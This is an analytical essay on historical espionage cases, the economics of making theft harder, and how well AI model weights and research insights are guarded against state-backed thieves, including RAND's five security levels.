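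The total effect is less certain. The 2017 draft put West Germany's productivity lead in 1989 at 189 percent and estimated that it would have been 6.3 points larger without spying. This means that East German productivity relative to the West would have been only 2 to 3 percent lower. In the published version, *Industrial Espionage and Productivity*, Glitz and Meyersson (2020) put that fall at 13.3 percent. The estimated total therefore depends heavily on the method, although both versions found a real gain. In electronics, the gain was large even in the draft, which estimated that the West's lead would have been 562 percent without spying instead of 416 percent.

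ITIF's *Industrial Espionage Reduced Productivity Gap* (2020), an American think tank's summary of another early version, reports a return of more than 500 to 1 on an €11 million program. That ratio is much less reliable than the basic finding because it depends on an uncertain estimate of the benefit and on what counts as a cost. For example, East German companies had to spend money turning stolen documents into products, and the spying also led to lost research.

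Glitz and Meyersson found that industries that received more stolen information tended to do less research of their own, as measured by patents. The historian Kristie Macrakis had already argued that the Stasi's technical spying ultimately failed, because it drew money away from East German science and because secrecy is bad for research. Glitz and Meyersson agree about the harm to research but conclude that the program was worthwhile overall. But their data end in 1989, so they could not measure how much the neglect of research would have hurt East Germany later.

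As with the weapons, a relatively small number of high-quality items accounted for most of the gain, so the volume of stolen material was a poor guide to its value. Industries that were already close to the Western level also benefited more, which again matches what happened with the weapons. East Germany may have gained more than most thieves would, because Western export controls prevented it from buying much of the technology openly, and a country that can buy the machines and hire foreign engineers has less need to steal.

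### When theft pays most

Stolen material is worth most when it is complete and the thief can already use it. Microsoft's signing key met both conditions. The B-29 nearly met them, because Tupolev had whole aircraft and an industry that could build most of the parts. The files on American stealth fighters were incomplete, and China had to spend years learning to make engines before it could benefit fully from them.

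An owner who cannot protect everything should therefore find out what its rivals still lack and guard that most carefully. In 1945 the Soviet Union was shortest of uranium, and security at Los Alamos could not stop it from getting more. But a rival that already has factories, materials and experts may need only one more document.

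## Which secrets were kept, and how biased is the record?

Several famous secrets stayed hidden for as long as their owners needed. Two of them, the atomic bomb and the breaking of Germany's Enigma cipher, were kept from Germany but not from the Soviet Union. In each case both countries faced much the same security program, so the different outcomes were probably due mostly to differences between their spies.

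### The atomic bomb

As the National Museum of Nuclear Science & History's *Espionage* (2014) points out, neither Germany nor Japan infiltrated the Manhattan Project.

*What did the Nazis know about the Manhattan Project?* (Wellerstein, 2013) found very few signs that Germany had learned of the project. After Germany surrendered, Britain held ten of its nuclear scientists in a country house with hidden microphones. When they heard about Hiroshima, Werner Heisenberg suggested that "some dilettante in America" was bluffing. The transcripts do not settle whether Germany knew about the project, because the scientists may have suspected the microphones, and Kurt Diebner, who ran a separate research group, said almost nothing.

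A message from early 1945 is better evidence. German intelligence radioed questions to an agent in the United States, not knowing that the FBI controlled him. It asked where the Americans were making heavy water and how their laboratories protected people from neutrons. Whoever wrote the questions knew almost nothing about the project. By then the Americans had built enormous reactors at Hanford, in Washington state, that used graphite instead of heavy water.

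Germany does not seem to have tried very hard to find out. Its scientists thought they were well ahead and expected the Allies to want to buy their reactor research. In 1942 the Soviet physicist Georgy Flerov guessed that the Americans were working on a bomb because they had stopped publishing on uranium. German scientists could have noticed the same silence, but apparently drew no conclusion from it. Groves also fed Germany false information. According to his biographer Stan Norris, in 1944 he used captured German agents to report that a few people at certain universities, none of them connected to the project, were doing atomic work. Groves thought Germany would believe in a small effort more readily than in none.

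There is much less evidence about Japan. A Japanese documentary that Wellerstein discusses with a reader describes analysts who noticed odd behaviour by the bomber unit that would drop the atomic bombs. But by 1945 they had apparently concluded that the United States was not enriching uranium.

The secret needed to last only about three years, and most of the project's workers did not know what they were making.

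### Enigma

Germany's armed forces used the Enigma machine to encrypt much of their radio traffic. Polish mathematicians broke an early version before the war, and British codebreakers at Bletchley Park read messages from later versions on a large scale. Thousands of people worked there, and the codebreaking had to stay secret until Germany's defeat in 1945.

In the summer of 1943, a Swiss-American in the US Department of the Navy told German military intelligence that the Allies were reading all the orders to U-boats, according to Chris Intel Corner (2014), a blog on wartime codebreaking. The German navy's cipher experts played down the possibility that anyone could have broken their cipher machine by analysis, and blamed captured key lists instead.

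Accounts differ on how much Germany did about the warning. Times Higher Education's *Misplaced trust in signal security* (2007), a review of a book by the historian Rebecca Ratcliff, says it took little action. *Der Fall Wicher*, a declassified American study, describes many changes to the machine and how operators used it, and says that by 1944 the Germans behaved as if they knew the Allies were reading their messages, but still suspected traitors or stolen keys. They kept using Enigma. The Allies encouraged the mistake by sending aircraft to "find" ships whose positions they already knew. The secret survived largely because the Germans misjudged a correct report, which a security program cannot count on.

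The Soviet spy John Cairncross, who had earlier passed on British atomic papers, used his language skills to get a transfer to Bletchley Park. Station HYPO's *The Imitation Game and the Real John Cairncross* (2026) says he gave the Soviets general information about British codebreaking and decrypted messages from Tunny, an advanced cipher machine that senior German commanders used. It also credits him with helping the Red Army prepare for the battle of Kursk in 1943. The Kursk claim is open to some doubt, because Sigint Historian (2025), a blog that examined newly released MI5 files, found that Cairncross had first named a different battle, Kharkov.

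He confessed to MI5 in 1964, and *The civil servant who spied for the Soviet Union for 15 years* (Markson, 2025) dates his spying from 1936 to 1951. The British government did not confirm that it had broken Enigma until 1974, but Soviet intelligence, the foreign service Britain most feared after the war, had known about the codebreaking since the middle of the war.

### Stealth aircraft and public-key cryptography

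The F-117, the first operational stealth aircraft, flew in 1981, but the Pentagon did not reveal it until November 1988. The Air Force based it at a remote airfield in Nevada and for years flew it only at night. Thousands of people built, flew or maintained it. The Soviet Union had good reason to look for it, because the US defense secretary had announced in 1980 that the country was developing aircraft that radar could hardly detect.

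At least one insider tried to sell stealth secrets to Moscow. In December 1984 the FBI arrested Thomas Cavanagh, a Northrop engineer who had offered documents on another stealth program to undercover agents posing as Soviet officers. Nobody outside Russia can rule out that a different insider succeeded. In the 1991 Gulf War, Iraq's air defences, many of them Soviet-made, shot down no F-117s. This suggests that Moscow had not found a good countermeasure, or at least had not given one to Iraq.

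The British electronic intelligence agency, GCHQ, kept a mathematical idea, public-key cryptography, secret for even longer. An ordinary cipher requires two people to share a secret key before they can exchange messages. Public-key cryptography uses two keys, so that anyone can encrypt a message with the published key but only the owner of the private key can read it. According to NSA's *Clifford Cocks, James Ellis, and Malcolm Williamson*, Ellis suggested this was possible as early as 1970, and GCHQ did not make the work public until 1997.

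However, two American researchers, Whitfield Diffie and Martin Hellman, published the same idea in 1976. *Whitfield Diffie Cryptologic Iconoclast*, a US government account, says they did not know of the British work. Times Higher Education's *Going to war over prime numbers* reports that Diffie accepts GCHQ's claim to have invented it in parallel. GCHQ therefore spent only six of the 27 years protecting something the rest of the world lacked, and the other 21 mostly hiding that it had been first.

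There is no sign that a foreign service was looking for the idea, but the KGB did have an agent inside GCHQ. Geoffrey Prime, a Russian-language specialist, worked there from 1968 to 1977 and spied for Moscow throughout. He probably never heard of the idea, since very few people knew about it and his job had nothing to do with it. Compartmentalization may have worked here, but with some luck, because the KGB could not ask Prime for something it did not know existed.

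### The hydrogen bomb: theft or rediscovery?

In early 1951 Edward Teller and Stanislaw Ulam worked out a design for a two-stage hydrogen bomb, in which radiation from an atomic bomb compresses a separate package of fusion fuel until it ignites. The United States tested the design in November 1952. The Soviet Union tested its own two-stage bomb three years later, and historians still disagree about whether it came up with the design independently.

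Klaus Fuchs could not have given away the Teller–Ulam design, because he had left Los Alamos in June 1946. But that spring he and the mathematician John von Neumann had designed an igniter for Teller's earlier bomb. It used radiation to heat and compress a small amount of fuel, and Goncharov (1997), in *Milestones in the History of Hydrogen Bomb Construction in the Soviet Union*, calls it the prototype of the Teller–Ulam design. Fuchs gave the Soviets a detailed description of the igniter in London on 13 March 1948. Goncharov names Aleksandr Feklisov as the officer who collected the papers, but De Geer (2018), in *Tales of the Soviet hydrogen bomb*, reports hearing a retired Soviet intelligence officer, Vladimir Barkovsky, say he had collected them himself. Both accounts agree that Fuchs handed over the idea of radiation compression.

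Soviet scientists made little use of Fuchs's igniter design. Goncharov explains in *The Race Accelerates* that they preferred a simpler igniter driven by a shock wave and set Fuchs's version aside without analysing it.

Few Soviet scientists could see the stolen material. In March 1949 Yulii Khariton asked for permission to show Igor Tamm, who led the group that included Andrei Sakharov, stolen data on how readily two forms of hydrogen fuse. According to Goncharov, in *Beginnings of the Soviet H-Bomb Program*, officials objected to showing the documents to "extra" people. They sent Tamm the numbers without the source on 27 April, twelve days after an American journal had published similar ones. Goncharov thinks that, despite the restrictions, Sakharov had learned about the stolen igniter designs by June of that year.

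The best evidence that the Soviets reached the two-stage design independently is a memo that Sakharov and Yakov Zeldovich wrote in January 1954. They sketched a heavy box with an atomic bomb at one end and fusion fuel at the other, but they expected hot gas to compress the fuel and deliberately left radiation out of the calculation. Anyone working from a stolen Teller–Ulam design would hardly have made that mistake. They and their colleagues did not realise that radiation would work until March or April.

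Wellerstein and Geist (2017), in *The secret of the Soviet hydrogen bomb*, argue that the fuel package in the sketch developed from Sakharov's own layered bomb, tested in 1953. They also note that Russia's security services never claimed credit for the two-stage design, even though this would have helped them discredit Sakharov when he became a dissident.

Scientific American's *The Riddle of the Third Idea* asks how an idea that Hans Bethe called "a stroke of genius" could occur to several Soviet physicists at once, three years after Teller. There are several theories:

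- **Fallout.** Hirsch and Mathews (1990), in *The H-Bomb*, suggested that debris from the 1952 American test revealed the compression, and Bethe agreed that it could have. But a Soviet laboratory report by Kurchatov, Baranov and colleagues (1955), *On the Properties of the Atomic Bombs Detonated on the Marshall Islands*, says the first comprehensive study of American fallout took place between March and June 1954. Aircraft over the Soviet Union detected nothing unusual until 20 March, and the samples were much weaker than expected. The physicists would have needed the results almost immediately.
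- **An unknown spy.** Danny Stillman, the former Los Alamos scientist who defended China's weapon designers, argued in a book with Thomas Reed that a spy at Los Alamos had given Moscow the secret. Historians called the case sketchy but worth investigating, according to Physics Today's *Did the Soviets steal the hydrogen bomb idea from the US?* (2008).
- **A lost document.** In January 1953 the physicist John Wheeler lost a top-secret paper about the bomb on a train, as American Institute of Physics' *How the Nation's Hydrogen Bomb Secrets Disappeared* recounts. The FBI never found out what had happened to it. If Moscow had the paper, however, it is hard to see why the Soviet government ordered a bigger single-stage bomb that November.

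A simpler explanation is that the Americans showed it could be done when they tested a very powerful hydrogen bomb on 1 March 1954. Soviet scientists had just proved that one of their designs would not work and were losing faith in another, so they concluded that the Americans must be using two stages. The Teller–Ulam design was therefore probably kept secret, but the secrecy protected the American lead for only about three years.

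### What a list of thefts leaves out

The historical record makes spies look more successful than they are. People remember dramatic thefts because they lead to trials, books and official inquiries. Nobody writes about a signing key that sits in a hardware security module for five years and then expires. Failed approaches to potential sources usually stay unknown too. Historians know about J. Robert Oppenheimer's rejection of the KGB's approach only because some of the agency's files became available.

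Undiscovered thefts have the opposite effect. By the end of the war, American authorities had identified only one of the six atomic spies described earlier, so a list drawn up in 1945 would have missed the other five.

Suppose a list contains 20 known thefts. If spies made N attempts and victims eventually discover a share d of the successful ones, then

success rate = 20 ÷ (d × N).

Nobody knows either d or N, and the answer depends heavily on both:

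| | 100 attempts | 1,000 attempts |
|---|---|---|
| Victims discover 80% of thefts | 25% | 2.5% |
| Victims discover 25% of thefts | 80% | 8% |

The same 20 cases are consistent with spies who nearly always succeed and spies who nearly always fail.

Even the true success rate could mislead. Suppose spies make 1,000 attempts and succeed 25 times. Better security then deters all but the most capable, who make 100 attempts and succeed 15 times. The success rate rises from 2.5% to 15%, but the owner loses ten fewer secrets.

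### What the espionage datasets can measure

The longest-running American dataset comes from PERSEREC, a research centre the Pentagon founded in 1986 because of John Walker's spy ring. *Espionage against the United States by American citizens, 1947-2001* (Herbig, Wiskoff and Riedel, 2002) analysed 150 cases. *Changes in Espionage by Americans* (Herbig, 2008) used a database that had grown to 173 people, mostly from open sources, and a later edition extended the coverage to 2015.

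The studies describe the spies' jobs, methods and motives, so they show what kinds of people get caught. They also give a minimum count of 173 spies in about 60 years, or roughly three a year. They cannot show how likely a cleared employee is to spy, because they miss those who were never caught. They also exclude foreigners and cases before 1947, and both exclusions apply to Fuchs.

Arrest dates can also mislead. Herbig (2017), in *The Expanding Spectrum of Espionage by Americans*, notes that a record 11 Americans were arrested for espionage in 1985. One of them, Walker, had been spying since 1967. A peak in arrests may therefore reflect better detection or luck more than an increase in spying.

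CSIS, a Washington research group, lists 224 publicly reported cases of Chinese espionage against the United States since 2000. The list leaves out spying on American firms in China, smuggling cases and more than 1,200 lawsuits over stolen intellectual property. Those lawsuits outnumber the listed cases more than five to one, so the total depends heavily on what CSIS chose to count.

According to EESC, a Lithuanian think tank, 31% of the 224 cases date from 2000 to 2012 and 69% from 2013 to 2023, a rise from about five a year to about fourteen. China probably spied more, but American prosecutors also made Chinese espionage a priority in 2018, and companies and journalists paid more attention to it. We can't tell from the list how much each of these contributed to the rise.

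Neither dataset includes secrets that nobody stole, so neither can show whether well-protected organisations lose fewer secrets than careless ones.

### What the kept secrets have in common

| Secret | Rival's effort | People who knew | How long it lasted |
|---|---|---|---|
| Atomic bomb, from Germany | Weak and late | Few knew the purpose, though hundreds of thousands worked on it | About 3 years, which was enough |
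| Enigma, from Germany | Strong motive, but misread a correct warning | Thousands | About 5 years, which was enough |
| F-117, from the Soviet Union | Probably strong | Thousands | At least 7 years, as far as anyone knows |
| Public-key cryptography | No sign of any | Very few | 6 years, until others invented it |
| Two-stage hydrogen bomb, from the Soviet Union | Strong | Probably hundreds | About 3 years, until the Soviets found it |

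The clearest successes involved a rival that was not looking hard or did not believe what it heard. It also helped that the atomic bomb and Enigma had to stay secret only until the war ended. Limiting the number of people who know should reduce the risk of a traitor, but Enigma stayed secret even though thousands knew about it, and keeping GCHQ's idea to a tiny circle could not stop outsiders from having it too. Good counterintelligence probably helped as well, since Germany was sending its atomic questions to the FBI.

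These are weak inferences from five cases, all well known because someone eventually told the story. Several features occur together, so it is impossible to say which one mattered. The comparison between Berlin and Moscow is stronger evidence, and it suggests that the attacker matters at least as much as the security program. Moscow had sympathisers with access to both secrets, while Berlin had very few. For the F-117 and the hydrogen bomb, the main evidence that security worked is that nobody has found a theft.

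## Is it worth raising an attacker's costs if theft cannot be ruled out?

Making theft harder is often worthwhile, even if the thief will probably succeed in the end. A security program can rarely expect to rule out theft by a foreign intelligence service, but it can aim to make theft slower, more expensive, riskier or easier to notice. How much this is worth depends mainly on how quickly the secret loses value and on whether the thief has another way in that is almost as good.

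### What a safe's rating means

Safe makers work towards the second goal. ULSE's *Standard for Burglary-Resistant Safes* (2005) sorts safes into classes such as TL-15 and TXTL-60X6. Safe & Vault Store, a retailer, explains that TL stands for "tool" and that the number is how many minutes the safe must resist an attack with tools. Safes in the top class must also withstand torches and explosives, on the body as well as the door. For gun safes, which are at the cheap end, the lowest level in UL Solutions' *Anti-theft Device Testing and Certification* is a five-minute attack by one technician with common hand tools. Buyers can use these ratings to judge how long the police would have to arrive, but no rating guarantees that a safe can't be opened.

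The US government rates its cabinets for classified papers by time too, but the time depends on how easily the owner could detect the break-in. According to the DoD Lock Program's *Security Filing Cabinets*, a Class 5 cabinet resists forced entry, which leaves obvious damage, for 10 man-minutes. It resists covert entry, which leaves traces an expert could find, for 30 man-minutes, and surreptitious entry, which leaves no traces, for 20 man-hours. A spy who wants the theft to stay secret therefore has to work 120 times as long as a burglar who doesn't care. Class 6 cabinets have no forced-entry requirement. This makes sense for papers such as code lists, because an owner who finds a broken cabinet can change the codes.

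### Protection has to outlast detection and response

A safe that resists tools for 15 minutes is not much use if the police take an hour. The security writer Winn Schwartau turned this into a general rule, which he calls time-based security:

P > D + R.

P is how long the protection holds, D is how long the owner takes to detect the attack, and R is how long the owner takes to respond. Schwartau's example is a jewellery shop with a plate-glass window. The glass breaks at once, so P is zero. The alarm goes off within a second and the robbers expect the police in two minutes, so they have 121 seconds to steal what they can.

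Schwartau also sets protection time to zero for computer networks, because nobody can measure how long their defences will hold. This assumption is cautious, but if it were true, paying for protection would be pointless. If the defences do hold for a while, the thief's free time is detection time plus response time minus protection time, so an extra hour of protection is worth as much as responding an hour faster. By its own account, Lockheed detected and responded to its 2011 attack before its defences failed, whereas RSA responded too late.

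Most of the available data suggests that thieves usually get data out before the victim discovers the attack. Farhang and Grossklags (2017), in *When to Invest in Security?*, searched a public database of 5,856 breach reports and found exact discovery times for 150 hacking and malware cases. Victims took 198 days on average to discover an attack, although they discovered about a third within 60 days. Only five cases recorded exactly when data first left the network, which ranged from two days to two months after the break-in. Four of these also had an exact discovery time, and in all four the data left before the discovery. This sample is tiny and probably biased, because a victim who stops a theft in time has less reason to report it.

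Detection seems to have become faster since then, but spies still stay hidden for a long time. *M-Trends 2026* reports that intruders in the cases Mandiant investigated in 2025 went unnoticed for a median of 14 days. But CyberScoop's *Officials warn about expansive, ongoing China espionage threat riding on Brickstorm malware* describes a suspected Chinese state campaign whose intrusions lasted 393 days on average. The real difference is probably smaller than it looks, because a few very long cases can raise an average much more than a median. RAND's suggested limit on outgoing data would stretch a theft of model weights to about 230 days. Intruders who stay hidden for 393 days could still finish, so the limit works only if someone also watches what leaves the network.

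### How much should an owner spend?

Gordon and Loeb (2002), in *The Economics of Information Security Investment*, proposed what became the best-known model for this decision. The net benefit of spending an extra amount z on security is

[v − S(z, v)]L − z.

Here v is the chance that an attack succeeds with the existing security, and S(z, v) is the chance after the extra spending. L is the damage from a theft multiplied by the chance that someone attempts it. The first part of the formula is therefore the reduction in expected loss, and the second is the cost.

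Gordon and Loeb assumed that security has diminishing returns, so each extra dollar reduces the risk by less than the one before. The owner should stop spending when another dollar would reduce the expected loss by only a dollar. For two broad families of S, the function relating spending to the probability of a breach, they proved that this optimal spending never exceeds 1/e, or about 37%, of vL, the expected loss without added security.

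A simple case shows where the 37% comes from. Suppose every extra dollar removes the same percentage of the remaining risk, so that S = v·e^(−kz), where k measures how effective the spending is. The best amount to spend is then ln(kvL)/k. As a share of the expected loss, this is

ln(x)/x, where x = kvL,

and no value of x makes it larger than 1/e.

An owner with a 50% chance of losing $100 million has an expected loss of $50 million, so the ceiling on its security spending is about $18.4 million. The right amount is often lower, because ineffective security isn't worth buying and very effective security provides enough protection for less. When spending the full $18.4 million is justified, it cuts the chance of theft from 50% to about 18% and reduces the expected loss by $31.6 million. Cutting the chance further, to 5%, would cost another $24 million but reduce the expected loss by only another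 $13.4 million.

The best program in this example still leaves the owner with almost a one-in-five chance of losing the secret, so a theft would not prove that the money was wasted.

Gordon and Loeb also found that some of the most exposed information is so hard to protect that security money does more good elsewhere. A file that dozens of suppliers already hold may be an example.

### When the 37% rule fails

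Mathematicians later extended the rule to many other cases. According to *Economics and Optimal Investment Policies of Attackers and Defenders in Cybersecurity* (Ebel and Mitra, 2022), the rule holds whenever S is log-convex, meaning that each extra dollar removes no larger a percentage of the remaining risk than the one before it.

Some security does not work like this. Willemson's *On the Gordon&Loeb Model for Information Security Investment* considers threats that an owner can remove completely by spending enough. It constructs examples that meet all of Gordon and Loeb's assumptions but in which the best spending is close to 50% of the expected loss. Relaxing one technical condition brings it close to 100%. In the example above, if $49 million would remove the whole risk and each dollar bought an equal share of the protection, the owner should spend all $49 million to avoid an expected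 loss of $50 million.

The rule can also fail when security has large fixed costs. Gordon and Loeb assumed that even a little spending reduces the risk slightly, but a half-finished secure building may protect nothing.

The original model also assumes that the attacker tries equally hard whatever the owner does. Ebel and Mitra added an attacker who weighs the gain against the cost. This attacker makes y attempts at a cost of c each, every attempt has a probability s of success, and the secret is worth G to the attacker. The attacker chooses y to maximise

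G[1 − (1 − s)^y] − cy.

The owner chooses its security first, knowing how the attacker will respond. Ebel and Mitra found that the owner should generally spend substantially more than the original model suggests, since an attacker who can keep trying is more dangerous. But in their model, the owner can also stop the attacks completely by lowering s below roughly c/G, because even the first attempt then costs more than the attacker can expect to gain from it.

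The last difficulty is deciding whose losses to count. *Investing in Cybersecurity* (2016) describes a version of the model that includes a breach's harm to other people and organisations. If the theft in the example would cost the owner $100 million and everyone else $400 million, the spending ceiling for society rises from $18.4 million to $92 million. The owner has no financial reason to spend the difference. Gordon and Loeb said their model was not meant for national assets or catastrophic losses, where it makes sense to pay extra to avoid a disaster. The 37% rule is therefore a useful check on a company's routine spending, but a poor guide to what a government should spend to protect a warhead design.

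### What delay is worth

Gordon and Loeb's model covers a single period, so it treats a theft next week and a theft in ten years as equally bad. Many secrets lose value as they age. If a secret loses half its value every h months, a theft delayed by t months takes only

2^(−t/h)

of the original value.

The table applies this to three secrets, with invented but plausible half-lives. An aircraft design with a ten-year half-life would still have about 6% of its original value when the aircraft retired after forty years.

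| Delay | Battle plan (half-life of one week) | Product plan (one year) | Aircraft design (ten years) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Four weeks | 6% | 95% | 99% |
| One year | Almost nothing | 50% | 93% |
| Five years | Almost nothing | 3% | 71% |

Keeping a battle plan secret for an extra month protects nearly everything that matters to an army, but the same month does almost nothing for an aircraft builder, who needs years of delay.

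Real secrets lose value less smoothly than this. A battle plan may keep its full value until the attack begins and then lose all of it in a day. A thief gains most from an aircraft design before the aircraft enters service, because there is still time to prepare countermeasures. Delaying a theft also stops being useful once the rival has developed the same thing itself.

An owner usually can't choose the date of a theft, but can make success less likely each year. Suppose that spies are equally likely to succeed at any moment and that they need w years on average. If the half-life h is also in years, the share of the original value that the thief can expect to get is

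h / (h + w ln 2).

In an earlier example, better security raised the average wait from one year to five. This would cut the thief's expected share from 59% to 22% for the product plan, from 94% to 74% for the aircraft design, and from 3% to under 1% for the battle plan. In all three cases, a thief who never stops trying eventually succeeds.

The product plan benefits most in percentage terms because its half-life is close to the time spies need to steal it. The battle plan was already likely to expire before anyone stole it, and the aircraft design stays valuable for so long that most thefts happen while it still matters. But an aircraft program can be worth billions, so saving 20% of its value may justify a much larger security budget than saving 37% of a product plan's.

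### Do states care what a theft costs?

The main objection to raising costs is that states can afford almost anything, which is largely true where money is concerned. Su Bin's hackers said they had spent about $400,000 on stealing the C-17 files. If each attempt costs that much and the secret is worth $50 million to the thief, Ebel and Mitra's attacker gives up when the chance of success falls below about 0.8%. If the secret is worth $5 billion, the chance has to fall below 0.008%, which no real program is likely to achieve. Doubling the price of an attempt would double these thresholds, but a rich state could still easily afford to try.

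However, a spy service also needs things that are hard to buy quickly, such as zero-days, trusted agents and secrecy. There is some evidence that scarcity of these things affects what spies do. The CIA's fear of a KGB trap helped delay its work with Adolf Tolkachev for more than a year, so Soviet surveillance deprived the CIA of a year of excellent intelligence even though it didn't stop a single theft. A shortage of couriers led the KGB into the mistake that exposed the Rosenbergs. The hackers who had Microsoft's signing key probably limited their targets to avoid discovery.

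The evidence on zero-days is mixed. The suspected Chinese hackers in the 393-day campaign seem to work hard to find new ones. Yoder, Wolfram and colleagues, who investigated the intrusions for Google, think the stolen data may help the hackers develop zero-days. Assured (2025) reports that they look for the source code of widely used business software. They probably would not spend a year inside a company's network for this if they already had all the exploits they wanted. But Google Cloud's *Announcing M-Trends 2026* (2026) estimates that attackers now begin to exploit a flaw an average of seven days before its fix comes out. Attackers as a group evidently find plenty of unknown flaws, though one in the particular system that guards a secret may be much harder to find.

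There is little public evidence of states abandoning a target completely, but failed operations usually stay secret. In the cases above, states waited, limited themselves or took risks, as one would expect if higher costs slow them down without stopping them.

Hausken (2006) recommends that companies study attackers the way they study business competitors. For an owner facing a state, this means finding out what the spy service is short of and making theft use up more of it. Having to risk an experienced agent may deter the service more than having to spend another million dollars.

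### When the thief takes another route

A blocked attacker may find an easier way in. Google Cloud says that espionage groups target devices at the edge of a network, such as the gateways that connect it to the internet, because ordinary security software often can't run on them. Yoder and colleagues found the suspected Chinese hackers in law firms and software providers, which could give them access to those companies' clients. The smaller contractors that lost F-35 data offered spies a similar way round the main builder's defences.

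Suppose a state can get a file by hacking its owner for $400,000, hacking a supplier for $600,000 or recruiting an employee for $2 million. If the owner improves its network until a break-in would cost $5 million, the state can hack the supplier instead, so the theft costs only $200,000 more than before, however much the owner spent. If the owner also stops sending the file to the supplier, the state has to recruit an employee, and the cost rises to $2 million. This second step adds far more to the cost of theft than the first, though it may cost the owner almost nothing. Further spending on the network is then useless until recruiting an employee would cost more than $5 million.

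Spending to block one route to a secret is worthwhile if the thief's next-best route is clearly more expensive, slower or easier to detect. Otherwise, the money is wasted. After Microsoft cancelled the stolen signing key, for example, the hackers had to go back to tricking people one at a time. An intelligence service that has to switch from hacking to recruiting insiders needs more time, and its agents can end up in prison. Su Bin's two hackers never faced trial, while Noshir Gowadia, an insider, received a 32-year sentence.

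A thief can also switch to a different victim. A jeweller with a better safe benefits if burglars rob the shop next door instead, but a government gains nothing from one contractor's excellent security if a foreign service can copy the same drawings from another. The government therefore has to consider everyone who holds the secret, and extra spending will often do the most good at the organisation with the weakest security.

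## How do AI weights differ from earlier secrets, and how well are they guarded?

A thief who steals a model's weights gets something close to a finished product. The closest equivalent among earlier secrets is the B-29 bomber, which Soviet engineers could take apart, measure and fly. But copying it took them two years and an aircraft industry, while anyone can copy weights as easily as any other large file. The leading AI companies probably guard their weights well enough to stop most criminals, but not a determined state.

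### A secret that works on arrival

Training a leading model takes a great deal of tacit knowledge, but running one takes much less, because the weights already contain the results of the makers' skill. The thief mainly needs computer chips. In 2024 RAND estimated that running a leading model cost less than half a cent per thousand tokens, the word fragments that a language model reads and writes. At that price, a billion tokens, or about 750 million words, would cost less than $5,000. Today's models may cost more or less, but the estimate suggests that a spy service could use a stolen model for a few important projects without an enormous data centre. A country that wanted the model to serve its whole economy would need vast numbers of chips, and a shortage could hold it back, as a shortage of uranium held back the Soviet bomb program.

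A stolen model can also help the thief use it. Unlike the plans for the plutonium bomb that Soviet engineers had, a model can write software and explain technical problems. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026), published in August, covers some models that the company has not released, including one for internal use known only as Model 2. On a test of how well models can substitute for Anthropic's researchers, Model 2 scored 62.8%, against 50.3% for the company's Mythos 5, according to *Anthropic Risk Report* by the blogger thezvi (2026). A thief with such a model might be able to replace some of the expertise that earlier thieves had to recruit or develop.

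Weights are large, which helps the defender, and a company can keep them in far fewer places than the Pentagon's contractors keep drawings. But customers use a commercial model around the clock over the internet, so its owner cannot simply keep it on computers with no internet connection, as was done with the most sensitive F-35 files. Anthropic's February 2026 risk report lists Claude Opus 4.6, then the company's best model, as available through Amazon's, Google's and Microsoft's cloud services as well as its own. Spies might reach the weights through any of these three suppliers. Amazon also hosts versions of Claude for the US government on its Secret and Top Secret clouds, where every user needs a clearance.

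RAND recommended developing something like a hardware security module for AI models, with an interface that lets people use the weights but not copy them. It also recommended confidential computing, the encrypted processing that Microsoft now uses for signing login tokens. Many of its experts agreed that confidential computing would be a major improvement, but in mid-2024 it was not ready for commercial use with AI models.

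A forged login has to pass through the owner's server, where someone may notice it, but a stolen model runs on the thief's own computers, so using it leaves no trace in the owner's logs. The owner is therefore most likely to notice the theft while the thief is copying the file.

Weights lose commercial value quickly. *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights*, a RAND study (Brass-Gershovich, Steratore and colleagues, 2026), reports that between 2012 and 2023 better methods halved the computing power needed for a given level of performance about every eight months. If that rate continued, matching a model that cost $100 million in computing to train would cost about $12.5 million two years later, even if chips got no cheaper. A rival would need to know the new methods to save that much. The danger of misuse fades more slowly, because a model that can help someone make a biological weapon can still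 do so after better models appear.

| | Plutonium bomb design | F-35 files | Signing key | Model weights |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Size | A set of papers | Terabytes | 256 bytes | Terabytes |
| Who holds copies | Scientists and technicians at one main laboratory | Many contractors | One company's login servers | The developer and a few cloud companies |
| What the thief still needs | Plutonium, factories and a test site | An advanced aircraft industry, or radars to counter the aircraft | Some knowledge of login systems | Suitable chips |
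| Can the owner cancel it? | No | No, but it can change parts of the design | Yes | No |
| How long it stays valuable | Until the rival has its own bomb | Decades | Until the owner replaces it | Months to a few years commercially, perhaps longer for misuse |

### What the thief still lacks

Someone with stolen weights can run the model and adapt it, but doesn't necessarily know how to build the next one. That takes training data, much more computing power and what Brass-Gershovich and colleagues call algorithmic insights, the techniques and design know-how that make models better or cheaper. The weights reveal some of these insights, but not all. A thief who gets only the weights has a model that may be out of date within a year or two, and then has to do original research or steal again.

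Insights are harder to guard than weights. Researchers keep them in code, documents and messages, and in their heads. A limit on outgoing data would stretch a theft of weights over months, but it would not stop a researcher from explaining an idea in conversation. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues identified 44 ways to steal insights. The experts they consulted thought that recruiting people or exploiting careless staff was highly feasible even for the weakest class of attacker. Rudman's panel believed that China had learned warhead secrets in much the same way, by drawing scientists into conversation.

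Brass-Gershovich and colleagues recommend compartmentalization as the main defence. A company that adopts it will face the problem Groves and Oppenheimer argued about at Los Alamos, because AI researchers also work faster when they can discuss each other's results. The strictest protection could include limits on researchers' travel and communication. A company may reasonably guard its weights much more strictly than its ideas, and Brass-Gershovich and colleagues allow for that.

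Some of the companies' secrets that are much smaller than weights have become very sensitive. Faisal writes that on 2 December 2026 the NSA warned that undisclosed discoveries by leading AI companies were a "significant threat" to cryptographic systems. A state that stole such a discovery, or made it independently, might be able to read messages it had already collected, as American codebreakers did with wartime Soviet cables. A mathematical method may fit in a few pages, so measures designed for terabytes of weights would do little to protect it.

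### RAND's five levels

RAND's security levels, SL1 to SL5, correspond to five classes of attacker, and each level includes the measures from the levels below.

| Level | Attackers it should usually stop | Some of the measures it adds |
|---|---|---|
| SL1 | Amateurs, and hackers who attack at random | A second proof of identity at login; records of access |
| SL2 | Professional hackers making a moderate effort | Weights kept only on servers; guarded data centres; outside security reviews |
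| SL3 | Crime syndicates, industrial spies and insiders | Software that limits copying; approval by more than one person; two independent layers of security |
| SL4 | Standard operations by leading state services | Hardware limits on outgoing data; confidential computing; four independent layers |
| SL5 | Top-priority operations by the most capable states | Weights on an isolated network except when serving users; supervised access for everyone; eight independent layers |

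The top two levels differ partly in how much a state wants the weights. RAND's fourth class covers operations that a leading service can carry out more than 100 times a year. The fifth covers the handful that the most capable states prioritize most. A company at SL4 might therefore be safe from a foreign service's routine operations but not from one that the country's leader directly ordered to get a particular model.

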